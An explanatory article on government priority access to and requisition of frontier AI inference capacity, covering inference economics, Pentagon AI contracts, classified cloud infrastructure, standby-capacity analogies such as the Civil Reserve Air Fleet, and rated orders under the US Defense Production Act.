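# Government priority access to and requisition of frontier AI inference capacity

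## What it means for a state to claim AI capacity

Priority access and requisition are two ways a state can obtain computing capacity for artificial intelligence ahead of other customers. Running an advanced AI model takes specialised chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are in limited supply. Human-level AI, meaning a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a skilled person, may at first need so much of both that only a few copies can run at once. Governments can bid for those copies like anyone else, but they also have legal powers that no commercial customer has. The argument that states would come first rests largely on those powers.

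### How a model runs

A developer makes a model by training it, which occupies many chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to get work out of it. Models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments somewhat shorter than a word, and inference has two stages. In the first, the chips process the whole request at once and keep the intermediate results in memory. In the second, they produce the answer one token at a time, reading the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) from memory again for each new token.

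That repeated reading takes about as long for one user as for several hundred, so operators serve many users from the same chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates how many users can efficiently share an Nvidia rack of 72 chips running Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable Chinese model with a trillion parameters. With requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, each added user increases the rack's total output, up to about 870 users at a time. Beyond that, the processors are fully occupied and each additional user only slows down the rest. With requests of 25,000 tokens, typical when a model writes software, the limit drops to 130.

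Inference capacity is the amount of model work that a stock of chips and power can do at one time. An instance is one running copy of a model, working on its own task, though instances on the same rack share one set of parameters. By this count, each of the 130 users has an instance that uses a little over half a chip.

The capacity of a given stock of chips depends heavily on the work they do. Epoch AI estimated that the Nvidia Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025, which contain about 3.4 million chips, could together produce 20 billion tokens a second when running Kimi K2.6 on short requests. On requests of 128,000 tokens, the same racks could produce 500 million tokens a second, one-fortieth as many.

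### Why the first human-level systems could be few

Early human-level AI could need far more than half a chip per instance. A larger model needs more memory and more computation for every token. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have also trained models to write out long reasoning before they answer, and each token of reasoning takes as much computation as a token of the answer. An operator can also run many attempts at the same problem in parallel and keep the best one, which multiplies the computation by the number of attempts. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) cites an extreme case in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

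Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the number of copies of a new model a developer can run depends on where the model's ability comes from. Once training ends, the developer can use the training chips for inference, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that they could then run "millions" of copies. But if the developer reaches a given level of ability by using 100 times more inference on each task instead of more training, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number 100 times more slowly. Either way, the model can do 1% as many tasks on its first day. Ord thinks there may be an initial period in which human-level AI costs more than the human labour it could replace.

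Ord treats all of this as one of two possibilities. In the other, developers spend the extra inference during training. They have a model produce good answers using a lot of inference, then train a new model to give answers of the same quality without it. If that succeeds, the final model is cheap to run and copies are plentiful. Ord does not claim to know which way developers will go. He had set out the core of the analysis earlier in the year in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

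Using data up to November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. They linked roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, to higher spending on inference. The link was much weaker on tests of mathematics and software engineering, possibly because better training accounts for more of the gains there.

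How many instances a state can claim depends on how many chips each one needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 400,000 chips available for inference and its best model needs 8 chips per instance. The developer can run 50,000 instances. A state that wants 5,000 of them takes 10% of the fleet, and other customers might notice slightly longer waits. If the model instead needs 200 chips per instance, the whole fleet can run only 2,000 instances, and the state cannot get its 5,000 even if everyone else is cut off. At 80 chips per instance, 5,000 instances would use the entire fleet. Below that number, the dispute is over how to share the fleet, but above it no rule for sharing can give the state what it wants, and it has to find more chips or accept fewer instances.

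### Whether capacity is short today

Frontier developers, the companies that train and run the most capable models, seem to be short of capacity at the end of 2026. In a survey by the research firm Futurum, reported in November by the industry analyst Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Anthropic's Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. These numbers probably overstate the physical shortage, because the question also covered subscription allowances, which developers can set low for purely commercial reasons.

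Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic had warned investors in its filings that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". According to Patience, Anthropic's listed commitments to buy computing power had reached roughly $895 billion by the time its shares began trading in November.

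Money alone does not fix the problem quickly. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on the year before. Microsoft nonetheless cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The shortage can also be of buildings rather than chips. *What if we run out of capacity*, an investor's collection of executives' remarks, includes an October 2025 remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that chips could sit in inventory for lack of buildings ready to plug them into.

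It is less clear whether the world as a whole is short of capacity. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that global inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year while rough proxies for demand were growing about 10-fold. It concluded that a crunch was "near, if not already here", though it called its estimates highly uncertain. By the same estimates, the Blackwell chips already sold could have handled every token the world was then processing, about 5 billion a second, with a model as large as Kimi K2.6, as long as the requests were short or medium in length. Capacity is tight for very long requests, the kind that AI agents make when they work through a large job.

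Much of the world's AI computing power also sits outside the top developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares are growing fast. The developers themselves also use many of their chips for work other than serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. A developer that turns customers away therefore does so partly because it would rather use its chips to build the next model. This means a state could draw on much more capacity than now serves paying users.

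### How fast the cost falls

Any shortage of a particular capability is also likely to be temporary, because its price falls quickly. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which uses prices up to October 2026, estimates a slower quality-adjusted fall of 71% a year, a factor of about 3.4. Even at that rate, the price halves in under seven months.

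The fall in prices comes almost entirely from new models. Posted prices for existing versions tend to stay the same, and buyers move to newer versions that offer more for the money. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model, at a fifth of the token price of GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Luna scored higher on 9 of the 23 benchmarks reported for both models and lower on 14. On recall from long documents, it scored 41.3% against GPT-5.5's 81.5%. A buyer who waits a few months therefore gets much of the old flagship's ability for a fraction of the price, but the newer model may lack abilities that an agent needs for long jobs.

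These rates give a rough idea of how long the imaginary state above would have to wait. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold saving each year to better algorithms alone, excluding cheaper hardware and competition. If the developer's fleet also grew 3.4 times a year, matching Epoch AI's worldwide figure, the number of instances it could run would rise about tenfold a year. The 2,000 instances would become 5,000 in about five months and 50,000 in under a year and a half. This rough estimate is somewhat optimistic for the state, since other customers' demand would be growing too. The state might also want the newer, more expensive model that would be available by then.

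### The ladder of claims

A state that does not want to wait has several ways to get capacity. They run roughly from the mildest to the strongest.

| Claim | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | It buys use of a model as any other customer would. | The US Defense Department's 2025 contracts with frontier developers |
| Reserved capacity | It pays a supplier to set capacity aside for it, whether or not it uses that capacity. | A commercial parallel: Anthropic's cloud contracts, under which, as Kahn reported, it owes much of the money regardless of use |
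| Priority | It requires a supplier to serve it first when there is not enough for all. | A rated order under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the US law of 1950 that lets the president direct private industry for national defense |
| Allocation | It decides how a supplier, or a whole industry, divides its output among users. | Petrol rationing in the Second World War |
| Exclusion of others | It forbids a supplier to serve certain users. | US export controls that keep advanced chips from some foreign buyers |
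| Requisition | It takes property, or the use of it, by compulsion and pays compensation. | Britain's use of the liner *QE2* as a troopship in 1982 |
| Nationalization | It takes ownership or lasting control of a company or project. | Britain's takeover of its coal mines in 1947 |

Purchase and reservation need the supplier's consent, while the other claims rely on law or the threat of it. The order is only approximate because the claims serve different purposes. Exclusion can be drastic and still bring the state no capacity. If a state bars foreign customers from a model, the freed chips go to whoever is next in the queue, unless the state has also bought or claimed them.

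The effect of an order also depends on who receives it. Most frontier developers rent at least some of their chips, so a state with priority at a developer may find that the developer's cloud provider has promised the same chips to someone else.

In the invented example, a state facing the 8-chip model could probably buy the 10% of the fleet it needs. It would need priority only if other customers had already reserved the whole fleet. As the requirement rises towards 80 chips per instance, the state's share grows until it displaces nearly everyone, and a developer seems unlikely to agree to that at an ordinary price. At 200 chips, priority over every other customer and requisition of the same 400,000 chips would each yield 2,000 instances. Requisition provides more than priority only if it reaches additional chips, such as those the developer was using for research or those that belong to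 other companies.

### Access, quantity and terms

When people say that a government "has" a model, they can mean at least three things. The government may have access, which is the right to use the model. It may have a certain amount of capacity, which determines how many instances it can run and for how long. Or it may have control over the terms of use, which determine what it may do with the model.

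Early access is the arrangement most easily mistaken for a larger claim on capacity. A government laboratory that tests a model a month before release gets it before any commercial customer, but may run only a handful of instances. Similarly, a subscriber who hits a usage limit has full access to a model but no capacity until the limit resets.

Access alone is worth even less under Ord's argument, because when more inference produces better answers, a user with more capacity gets a more capable AI under the same product name. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke, and said of AI, "I think that era is over." OpenAI had by then introduced a tier at ten times the price for the heaviest use of inference. A ministry with a basic subscription and a bank with a premium one may both say they use OpenAI's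 best model, but the bank will get better work from it.

Terms of use are also separate from capacity. Developers' contracts restrict what customers may do with a model, however much capacity they have bought. A defense ministry could reserve 5,000 instances and still have no right to use any of them for surveillance of its own citizens. A ministry with the right to every lawful use could still have its requests queued behind a software company's.

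A state using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, has access and is largely free of the developer's terms, but its capacity is limited to its own chips. The same would be true of a state that seized a developer's parameters but not its data centers. Ord notes that stolen parameters lose much of their value when running the model accounts for most of the expense. Such a state could run fifty instances of the 200-chip model if it had 10,000 chips of its own.

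## Buying and reserving capacity by contract

The US government has so far obtained frontier AI mainly by buying it. In July 2025 the Department of Defense (which the administration also calls the Department of War) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Later agreements brought AI models to most of the military's workforce and onto its classified networks, and in 2026 the department began looking to buy computing capacity itself. None of the publicly released terms guarantee the department a fixed amount of inference or priority over other customers.

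### The 2025 agreements

The awards came from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon unit that promotes the military's use of AI. CDAO (2025) wrote that the four companies would help it develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The office also planned to work with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to pool federal buying power for computing resources.

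Each award is a prototype other transaction agreement. According to Calibre Defence's *Defence AI*, this is a binding contract that lets the Pentagon pay for research and prototypes without following all the rules for ordinary government contracts. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they liked the Pentagon as a customer despite its procurement rules. They preferred contracts they could negotiate quickly and change as the work went on, which these agreements allow. If the Pentagon chose a prototype's maker competitively and the prototype succeeds, the law also lets the Pentagon award a production contract without a new competition, so a small agreement can quickly lead to a large one.

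The companies described the work differently. OpenAI (2025), whose award came a month before the others, listed health care for service members, analysis of purchasing data and cyber defense, all subject to its usage policies. Anthropic planned to build prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data and to help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, announced its award along with the sale of its products to the government, as Axios reported in *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

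Google came closest to describing a right to capacity. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, wrote that the Pentagon "may deploy" Google's own AI chips and would have access to all its AI infrastructure in the contiguous United States. This makes the Pentagon eligible to use any of those data centers but does not ensure that chips will be free. Neither the companies' announcements nor the government's mention a guaranteed quantity or priority over other customers. The unpublished text could contain such a clause, though it would be odd in a prototype agreement.

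The Pentagon also committed far less than the headline figure. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) values each agreement at $200 million, of which only $1,999,998 was committed at signing. It lists Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, which presumably received xAI's award. The contract database HigherGov, in *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, still showed about $2 million committed to OpenAI in a record last updated in March 2026, with the end date moved to June 2027. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* shows the same amount for Anthropic as of August 2025. The Pentagon may have spent more with both companies under other contract numbers.

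### How much capacity the money could buy

If renting an AI chip costs $3 an hour, one chip costs $26,280 for a year of 8,760 hours, and $200 million rents about 7,600 chips for a year. Real prices depend on the type of chip and the length of the contract. At $2 an hour, the same money would rent about 11,400 chips, and at $6 an hour, about 3,800.

AI developers rent computing power on a much larger scale. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, a startup that develops open models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for capacity. Saleem's *SpaceX Locks Google Into A $920 Million-Per-Month Compute Deal After Anthropic* reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, a rate at which $200 million would cover less than a week.

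By July 2026, the Pentagon had expanded its plans and was seeking $30 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal", ExecutiveBiz reported in *SpaceX in Negotiations With DOW Over AI Computing Capacity*. The table converts these sums into numbers of chips at $3 per chip-hour, and then into instances of the two imaginary models from the previous section, one needing 8 chips per instance and the other 200.

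| Sum | Chips for a year | Instances at 8 chips each | Instances at 200 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million, committed to each developer at signing | 76 | 9 | 0 |
| $200 million, the ceiling of each 2025 agreement | 7,600 | 950 | 38 |
| $1.8 billion, a year of Reflection's payments to SpaceX | 68,000 | 8,600 | 340 |
| $11 billion, a year of Google's payments to SpaceX | 420,000 | 52,500 | 2,100 |
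| $30 billion, the Pentagon's request for its AI Arsenal | 1.1 million | 143,000 | 5,700 |

The last row overstates what the Pentagon would get, because it would probably spend part of the money on buildings, software and staff. Still, the request is about the right size for the harder case, in which a state wants 5,000 instances of the 200-chip model. That would take a million chips and cost about $26 billion a year. A large military could plausibly pay that much, but it would also need a supplier with a million chips to rent. The 2025 agreements were too small to matter for capacity, even at their full ceilings.

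### The Pentagon's internal AI platform

The Pentagon gave its staff access to AI models through GenAI.mil, an internal platform that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) described Gemini as intended for all of the department's roughly 3 million civilian and military employees. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would follow, and its *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) presented the move as building on an earlier pilot program. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok went live on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon had also planned to include Anthropic's Claude, but it is missing because of a dispute over permitted uses.

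Use of the platform grew quickly. It had 1.7 million users by the end of August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*), and in September Graham reported more than 2 million users in one week (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The models on the platform may handle sensitive but not classified information. A person at OpenAI familiar with the platform's uses told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most military work is unclassified, and that much of it is paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

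All this probably takes little capacity. In GenAI.mil's first five months, users wrote "tens of millions" of prompts, by the Pentagon's count. If they wrote 90 million, each the size of Epoch AI's short request (8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out), the total would be 810 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the world's models were processing about 5 billion tokens a second, or that total about every three minutes. Users also set up hundreds of thousands of agents, which can send long requests repeatedly, so the true load may have been many times higher, but it would still have been a small share of the world's traffic.

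Civilian agencies have bought access even more cheaply. GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could use Grok for 42 cents until March 2027. At that price, xAI almost certainly did not promise anyone a fixed amount of capacity. A developer that sells at a nominal price is probably hoping for later contracts, and it has little reason to serve that customer first when chips run short.

### Classified networks

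Classified work runs on networks separate from the public internet, in buildings the government has approved for secret material, so the Pentagon cannot send a classified request to whichever commercial data center has free chips.

Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was the only frontier model authorized in classified settings until early 2026. The military used it partly through Palantir, a software contractor. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later recalled that the department's leaders were alarmed to realize it was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". He feared that the software might stop working or refuse a request in the middle of an operation, which a guaranteed quantity of chips would not have prevented.

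The Pentagon then signed up more suppliers. OpenAI published parts of its agreement, which lets the military use its models for all lawful purposes, with stated limits on autonomous weapons. OpenAI does not install its models on devices in the field, and it runs and updates its own software to check how the military uses them. The Pentagon therefore still depends on OpenAI's cooperation after the contract is signed. OpenAI also wrote that the Pentagon planned a working group with AI developers and cloud providers.

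In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (Department of War, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*). Oracle joined a few hours after the first seven, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The companies agreed to provide resources for running their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers information classified as secret, and the Pentagon uses Level 7 for more highly classified systems. The release gives no number of chips or instances.

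The government's choice of companies affects its access to capacity. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent computing power to AI developers, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. Agreements with both developers and their suppliers reduce the risk of conflicting claims on the same chips. Agreements with several developers also give the government some protection against a shortage at any one of them. That protection would disappear if only one developer had a human-level system, or if all of them were short of capacity at once.

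### Infrastructure for government use

Commercial customers cannot use chips inside a classified data center, so those chips are in practice reserved for the government, however they are labeled in the contract. Cloud companies have built such facilities for years and are now installing AI chips in them. Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US agencies, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity in its government and classified regions.

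Several smaller announcements followed in the summer of 2026:

- In June, Amazon opened a cloud for contractors' secret work and offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, as Konkel (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*.
- In July, the AI cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos said that they would run CoreWeave's service inside data centers approved for highly classified work, according to Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*.
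- In August, Amazon and Nvidia announced federal "AI factories" with 100,000 chips, as Edwards (2026) reported in *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*.

Without displacing other users, a separate government fleet of 100,000 chips could run 12,500 instances of a model that needs 8 chips per instance, but only 500 of one that needs 200. If the government needed more, it would have to move classified work to commercial data centers, which takes time because it would first have to approve the buildings and staff. A separate fleet gives a state a secure minimum of capacity but makes it harder to expand quickly.

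The Pentagon has also looked for capacity on the commercial market. Rooprai of Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in July 2026 that SpaceX was in talks to provide the Pentagon with billions of dollars' worth of data center capacity for running AI models, though the talks could still fall apart. Fortune (2026) wrote that such a deal would be evidence that SpaceX could make a lasting business of renting out computing power. Unlike the 2025 agreements, the deal would involve buying an amount of computing, and the Pentagon could choose which models to run on it if their developers agreed.

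The government can also influence capacity as a landlord. In July 2026, OpenAI was negotiating to lease a data center on federally owned land in Ohio, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which AI company would get the government-controlled power there, according to *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026). In November the Pentagon invited bids for private data centers on nine military sites. Builders must also supply enough generating capacity to keep the power on through a 14-day failure of the public grid, the Russian trade site ServerNews reported in *ЦОД с боеприпасами* (2026). A government could write a right to priority into such a lease, and an applicant who badly needed the power would find it hard to refuse.

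### Reserved and standby capacity

A state that needs capacity only intermittently can contract for standby capacity instead of paying to reserve capacity all year. The supplier keeps selling the capacity to others but agrees in advance to hand it over when the state calls for it.

Paying for the right to call on chips when needed, instead of reserving them all year, can save a state a lot of money. Running 5,000 instances of the 8-chip model takes 40,000 chips, which cost about $1.05 billion to reserve for a year at $3 per chip-hour. If the state needs them for only 30 days, it uses about $86 million of chip time. It should pay at most the difference, roughly $965 million, for the right to call on them, including any compensation for customers who lose service. A supplier that can interrupt its other work cheaply will accept far less.

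Standby saves money in this calculation only if the state needs the capacity occasionally. A government that wanted human-level AI every day for research or intelligence work would save nothing and would have to buy or reserve the capacity like any other steady customer.

The United States has used advance agreements of this kind in other industries. Three examples show how a state can get priority without taking anything by force, and how much the terms depend on the size of its demand.

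#### Priority telephone calls

Telephone networks jam in emergencies because too many people call at once. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian US agency, runs two services that help officials get through. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service works mainly on landlines, where users dial an access number and enter a personal code. Users of the Wireless Priority Service dial *272 before the number on a mobile phone. Hospitals, utilities and some other private organizations with emergency duties can also enroll.

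Users of priority telephone services decide when to invoke priority, and no one has to declare an emergency first. The network then places the call ahead of ordinary ones waiting for the next free line or radio channel. In the services' traditional form, a priority call does not cut off a conversation in progress. The government pays telephone companies to build and maintain the feature. Other callers may wait longer, but the Federal Communications Commission has required participating mobile companies to keep a reasonable amount of spectrum available to the public.

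FirstNet, a mobile network for police, firefighters and other emergency workers, goes further by giving them both priority and preemption, meaning that the network can remove ordinary users to make room for them. AT&T built the network and provides this access under a 25-year contract signed in 2017, in return for $6.5 billion and the use of a valuable band of public spectrum. It may sell spare capacity to its other customers.

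An AI developer could easily copy the basic mechanism. Requests to a model already wait in queues, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell faster or more reliable service at a higher price. A government code attached to a request could move it to the front of the queue. But the telephone services work because official calls are a tiny fraction of the traffic. If the state's priority requests took up half of a developer's chips, other users would wait a long time, much as if the state had taken those chips. An agreement for AI would therefore need to limit the amount of priority use, and the state might reach that limit when it most wanted more capacity.

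#### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

Since the early 1950s, US airlines have pledged aircraft to the military through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Joining is voluntary, but an airline that has pledged an aircraft must provide it when the military calls for it. The military can activate the fleet in three stages, each giving it access to more aircraft. The first is for a regional crisis, the second for a major war and the third for national mobilization. The head of US Transportation Command can activate a stage with the approval of the secretary of defense. Airlines keep operating the aircraft with their own crews. They generally have 24 hours to make aircraft available in the first two stages and 48 hours in the third.

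The military pays for the missions at rates set in advance. Airlines in the fleet benefit more from peacetime work, because they can compete for the military's regular passenger and cargo business, and those that pledge more are entitled to a larger share of it. An airline therefore earns money from the scheme every year, even though the military seldom activates it.

The US Department of Defense has called up aircraft that airlines committed to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet in three conflicts. It activated the program's first stage in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the second in January 1991. It used the first stage again in February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq. In August 2021 it called up 18 aircraft from six airlines to carry Afghanistan evacuees onward from bases outside the country. It has never used the third stage.

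The effect on other passengers has depended on how many aircraft the government used. The eighteen it used in 2021 were a negligible part of the American fleet, and airlines expected little disruption. It used many more in the Gulf War, and airlines worried about losing customers to competitors that had pledged less. An AI developer would similarly worry that if its customers lost service for a month while a rival's did not, many might never come back.

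The fleet is probably the best model for standby AI capacity, because it deals with large amounts and spreads the burden over a whole industry. A first stage might claim 5% of each developer's chips and a third stage half of them, with fixed payments for each stage. Developers could also release chips without cutting off customers by pausing training runs, which they can save and resume later. As the previous section noted, Anthropic spent about four times as much on computing and infrastructure for research and development as on serving tokens in the first half of 2026. Pausing a run would delay the company's next model, which may do it serious harm in a close race.

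Two features would be harder to copy. A military pilot can board a civilian aircraft without changing it, while a commercial data center needs security approval before it can handle secrets, so the government would have to inspect and approve standby facilities in advance. Peacetime government business is also a weak reward. The $200 million ceiling of Anthropic's 2025 agreement would have covered only about 15 days of its spending on serving customers in early 2026. A developer would lose little by turning such business down, unless the government offered something scarcer than money, such as the power and land discussed above.

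#### Satellite images of Afghanistan

When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the Colorado company Space Imaging owned Ikonos, the one commercial satellite that could photograph the country at a resolution of about one meter. The National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which supplied maps and images to the US military, bought exclusive rights to the satellite's pictures of the area for about $1.9 million for the first month. The agency renewed the deal once and let it lapse in early December.

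The government could have restricted Space Imaging's pictures by order, because the company's license allowed officials to do so for reasons of national security, a power known as shutter control. Buying the pictures instead avoided a likely legal challenge from news organizations, and the company was paid. Critics called the purchase "checkbook shutter control" because it had the same effect on everyone else. Journalists and aid groups could not buy new Ikonos images of the war zone at any price.

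The purchase was cheap because it covered a small part of the world for two months, and it was effective because Ikonos had no close commercial rival. A state that bought all the output of a frontier AI developer would have neither advantage. It would have to outbid the developer's customers for every kind of work, at a cost of billions of dollars, and those customers could switch to another developer with a similar model. An exclusive deal would be more practical for a narrow product, such as a model specialized in finding software flaws, or for the first few weeks after one developer reached human-level AI. The developer might then have no rival and few instances to sell, so buying them all could cost less than a legal fight over them.

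### Proposals for a compute reserve

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud providers and other operators to "codify priority access to computing resources" in a national emergency. The purpose resembles that of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, but the plan does not specify stages, amounts or payment. The Pentagon's May 2026 announcement of the eight agreements mentions neither emergencies nor priority, so those agreements do not appear to carry out the recommendation.

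Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a different arrangement in November 2025, after a dispute over whether OpenAI wanted government guarantees for its debts. He wrote that governments might build and own AI infrastructure, and that a "strategic national reserve of computing power" made sense. The government would decide how to use the computing power and would receive any financial gain. Altman has a commercial interest in the idea, since a government that buys large amounts of computing power would probably also buy models to run on it. The Pentagon's proposed AI Arsenal may become such a reserve, depending on how much of the $30 billion goes into capacity the Pentagon controls.

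Unlike the oil in the US petroleum reserve, computing capacity cannot be stored for later use. An hour of unused chip time is lost, and a chip left idle for several years will be far behind newer ones. A sensible compute reserve would therefore keep its chips busy on interruptible work, such as scientific research, and replace them regularly. The Energy Department's national laboratories already run large computers for research, and in October 2025 the department announced one with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The government could use machines like this for urgent work without displacing commercial customers.

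Chips alone would not give a government human-level AI. With its own reserve, it could run any open-weight model, but to run the best private model it would need the developer's permission and probably help from its engineers. A reserve contract would have to include a right to install each new model on the government's machines, because otherwise the government could have the chips and still have to wait for the developer to agree to terms.

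## Priority and allocation orders under the US Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the main US law that may let the government order AI inference capacity it cannot get by agreement. Congress passed it in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that military orders would not have to wait behind civilian ones. The Pentagon still places roughly 300,000 priority orders a year under the act, mostly for parts and equipment. As far as is publicly known, the government had not used it to claim time on an AI model by early December 2026, although the Pentagon had threatened to use it against Anthropic in February in a dispute over terms of use.

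### The powers in Title I

Title I gives the president three powers, set out in the *2018 US Code* (2018). The president can require a company to carry out a contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before its other contracts, and can require any company capable of doing the work to accept such a contract. The president can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding how suppliers divide them among users.

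The legal meaning of "national defense" goes well beyond the armed forces. It includes energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the priority system. An agency could therefore probably claim AI capacity to fix software flaws in the power grid or to design a vaccine during a pandemic. It would have more trouble justifying an order meant only to speed up economic growth.

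The priority and acceptance powers do not cover employment contracts, so the government can order a developer to run its model but not order the developer's engineers to stay in their jobs.

News reports that a president has invoked the Defense Production Act often refer to Title III, under which the government pays companies to expand production. The administration did this for fuel in October 2026, as CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). Title III money could help build data centers, though probably too slowly to relieve a sudden shortage. Title I only moves existing capacity from one user to another.

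### How a rated order works

The usual tool is a rated order, which a supplier must accept and fill before its ordinary orders. The president has delegated authority over rated orders for most industrial goods and services to the Commerce Department, which lets the Pentagon and several other agencies place them for approved programs. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure.

A rated order must include a rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), an authorized signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the regulation. The rating consists of the letters DO or DX and a code for the program, such as A7 for defense electronics and communications equipment. A DO order takes priority over all unrated orders. A DX order, which the Pentagon reserves for a few top-priority programs, also takes priority over DO orders. The Commerce Department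 can also issue a directive that outranks both.

The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. For emergency preparedness orders, the agency can set a deadline as short as six hours if a disaster has happened, or twelve hours if one is imminent. Even 15 working days, or about three weeks, is short compared with the roughly five months that the hypothetical state in the first section would wait for its 5,000 instances.

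#### Grounds for refusal

A supplier cannot refuse a rated order because it has promised the capacity to ordinary customers. If it cannot meet the delivery date even after putting those customers off, it must say so and offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also turn down a DO order that would delay a rated order it has already accepted. Otherwise, it may refuse only in a few cases:

- The buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
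- The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer is a private company that makes the item or performs the service itself.
- Filling the order would break another Commerce Department rule or order under the same laws.

The exception for a supplier's own use could matter a great deal for the first human-level systems, because developers usually run a new model internally before selling it. A developer that has never sold access to the model could argue that it is for its own use and refuse a rated order. If the developer has sold a little access, it must accept rated orders only up to the quantity or the share of production that it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater.

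The government would probably reply that the item is inference in general, which the developer sells every day. The optional grounds for refusal also apply only if the Commerce Department does not direct otherwise, so the department could override a refusal based on them.

#### Price

A supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or attach different terms. But the government gets no discount, and under the U.S. Code it may not use the Act to impose price controls unless Congress approves them by joint resolution. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the agency would need about $2.6 billion a year in its budget to run 500 instances of the 200-chip model.

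In a severe shortage, the most desperate customers might offer ten times the usual price, but the government would still pay what the developer charges for similar orders. If the developer raised its prices for everyone, the government would pay more too.

#### Suppliers further down the chain

A company that receives a rated order must use the same rating when it buys what it needs to fill the order. A developer that rents chips from Amazon would have to place a rated order with Amazon for any extra capacity, and Amazon would have to put that order ahead of unrated ones. This largely solves the problem of a cloud provider that has promised the same chips to someone else.

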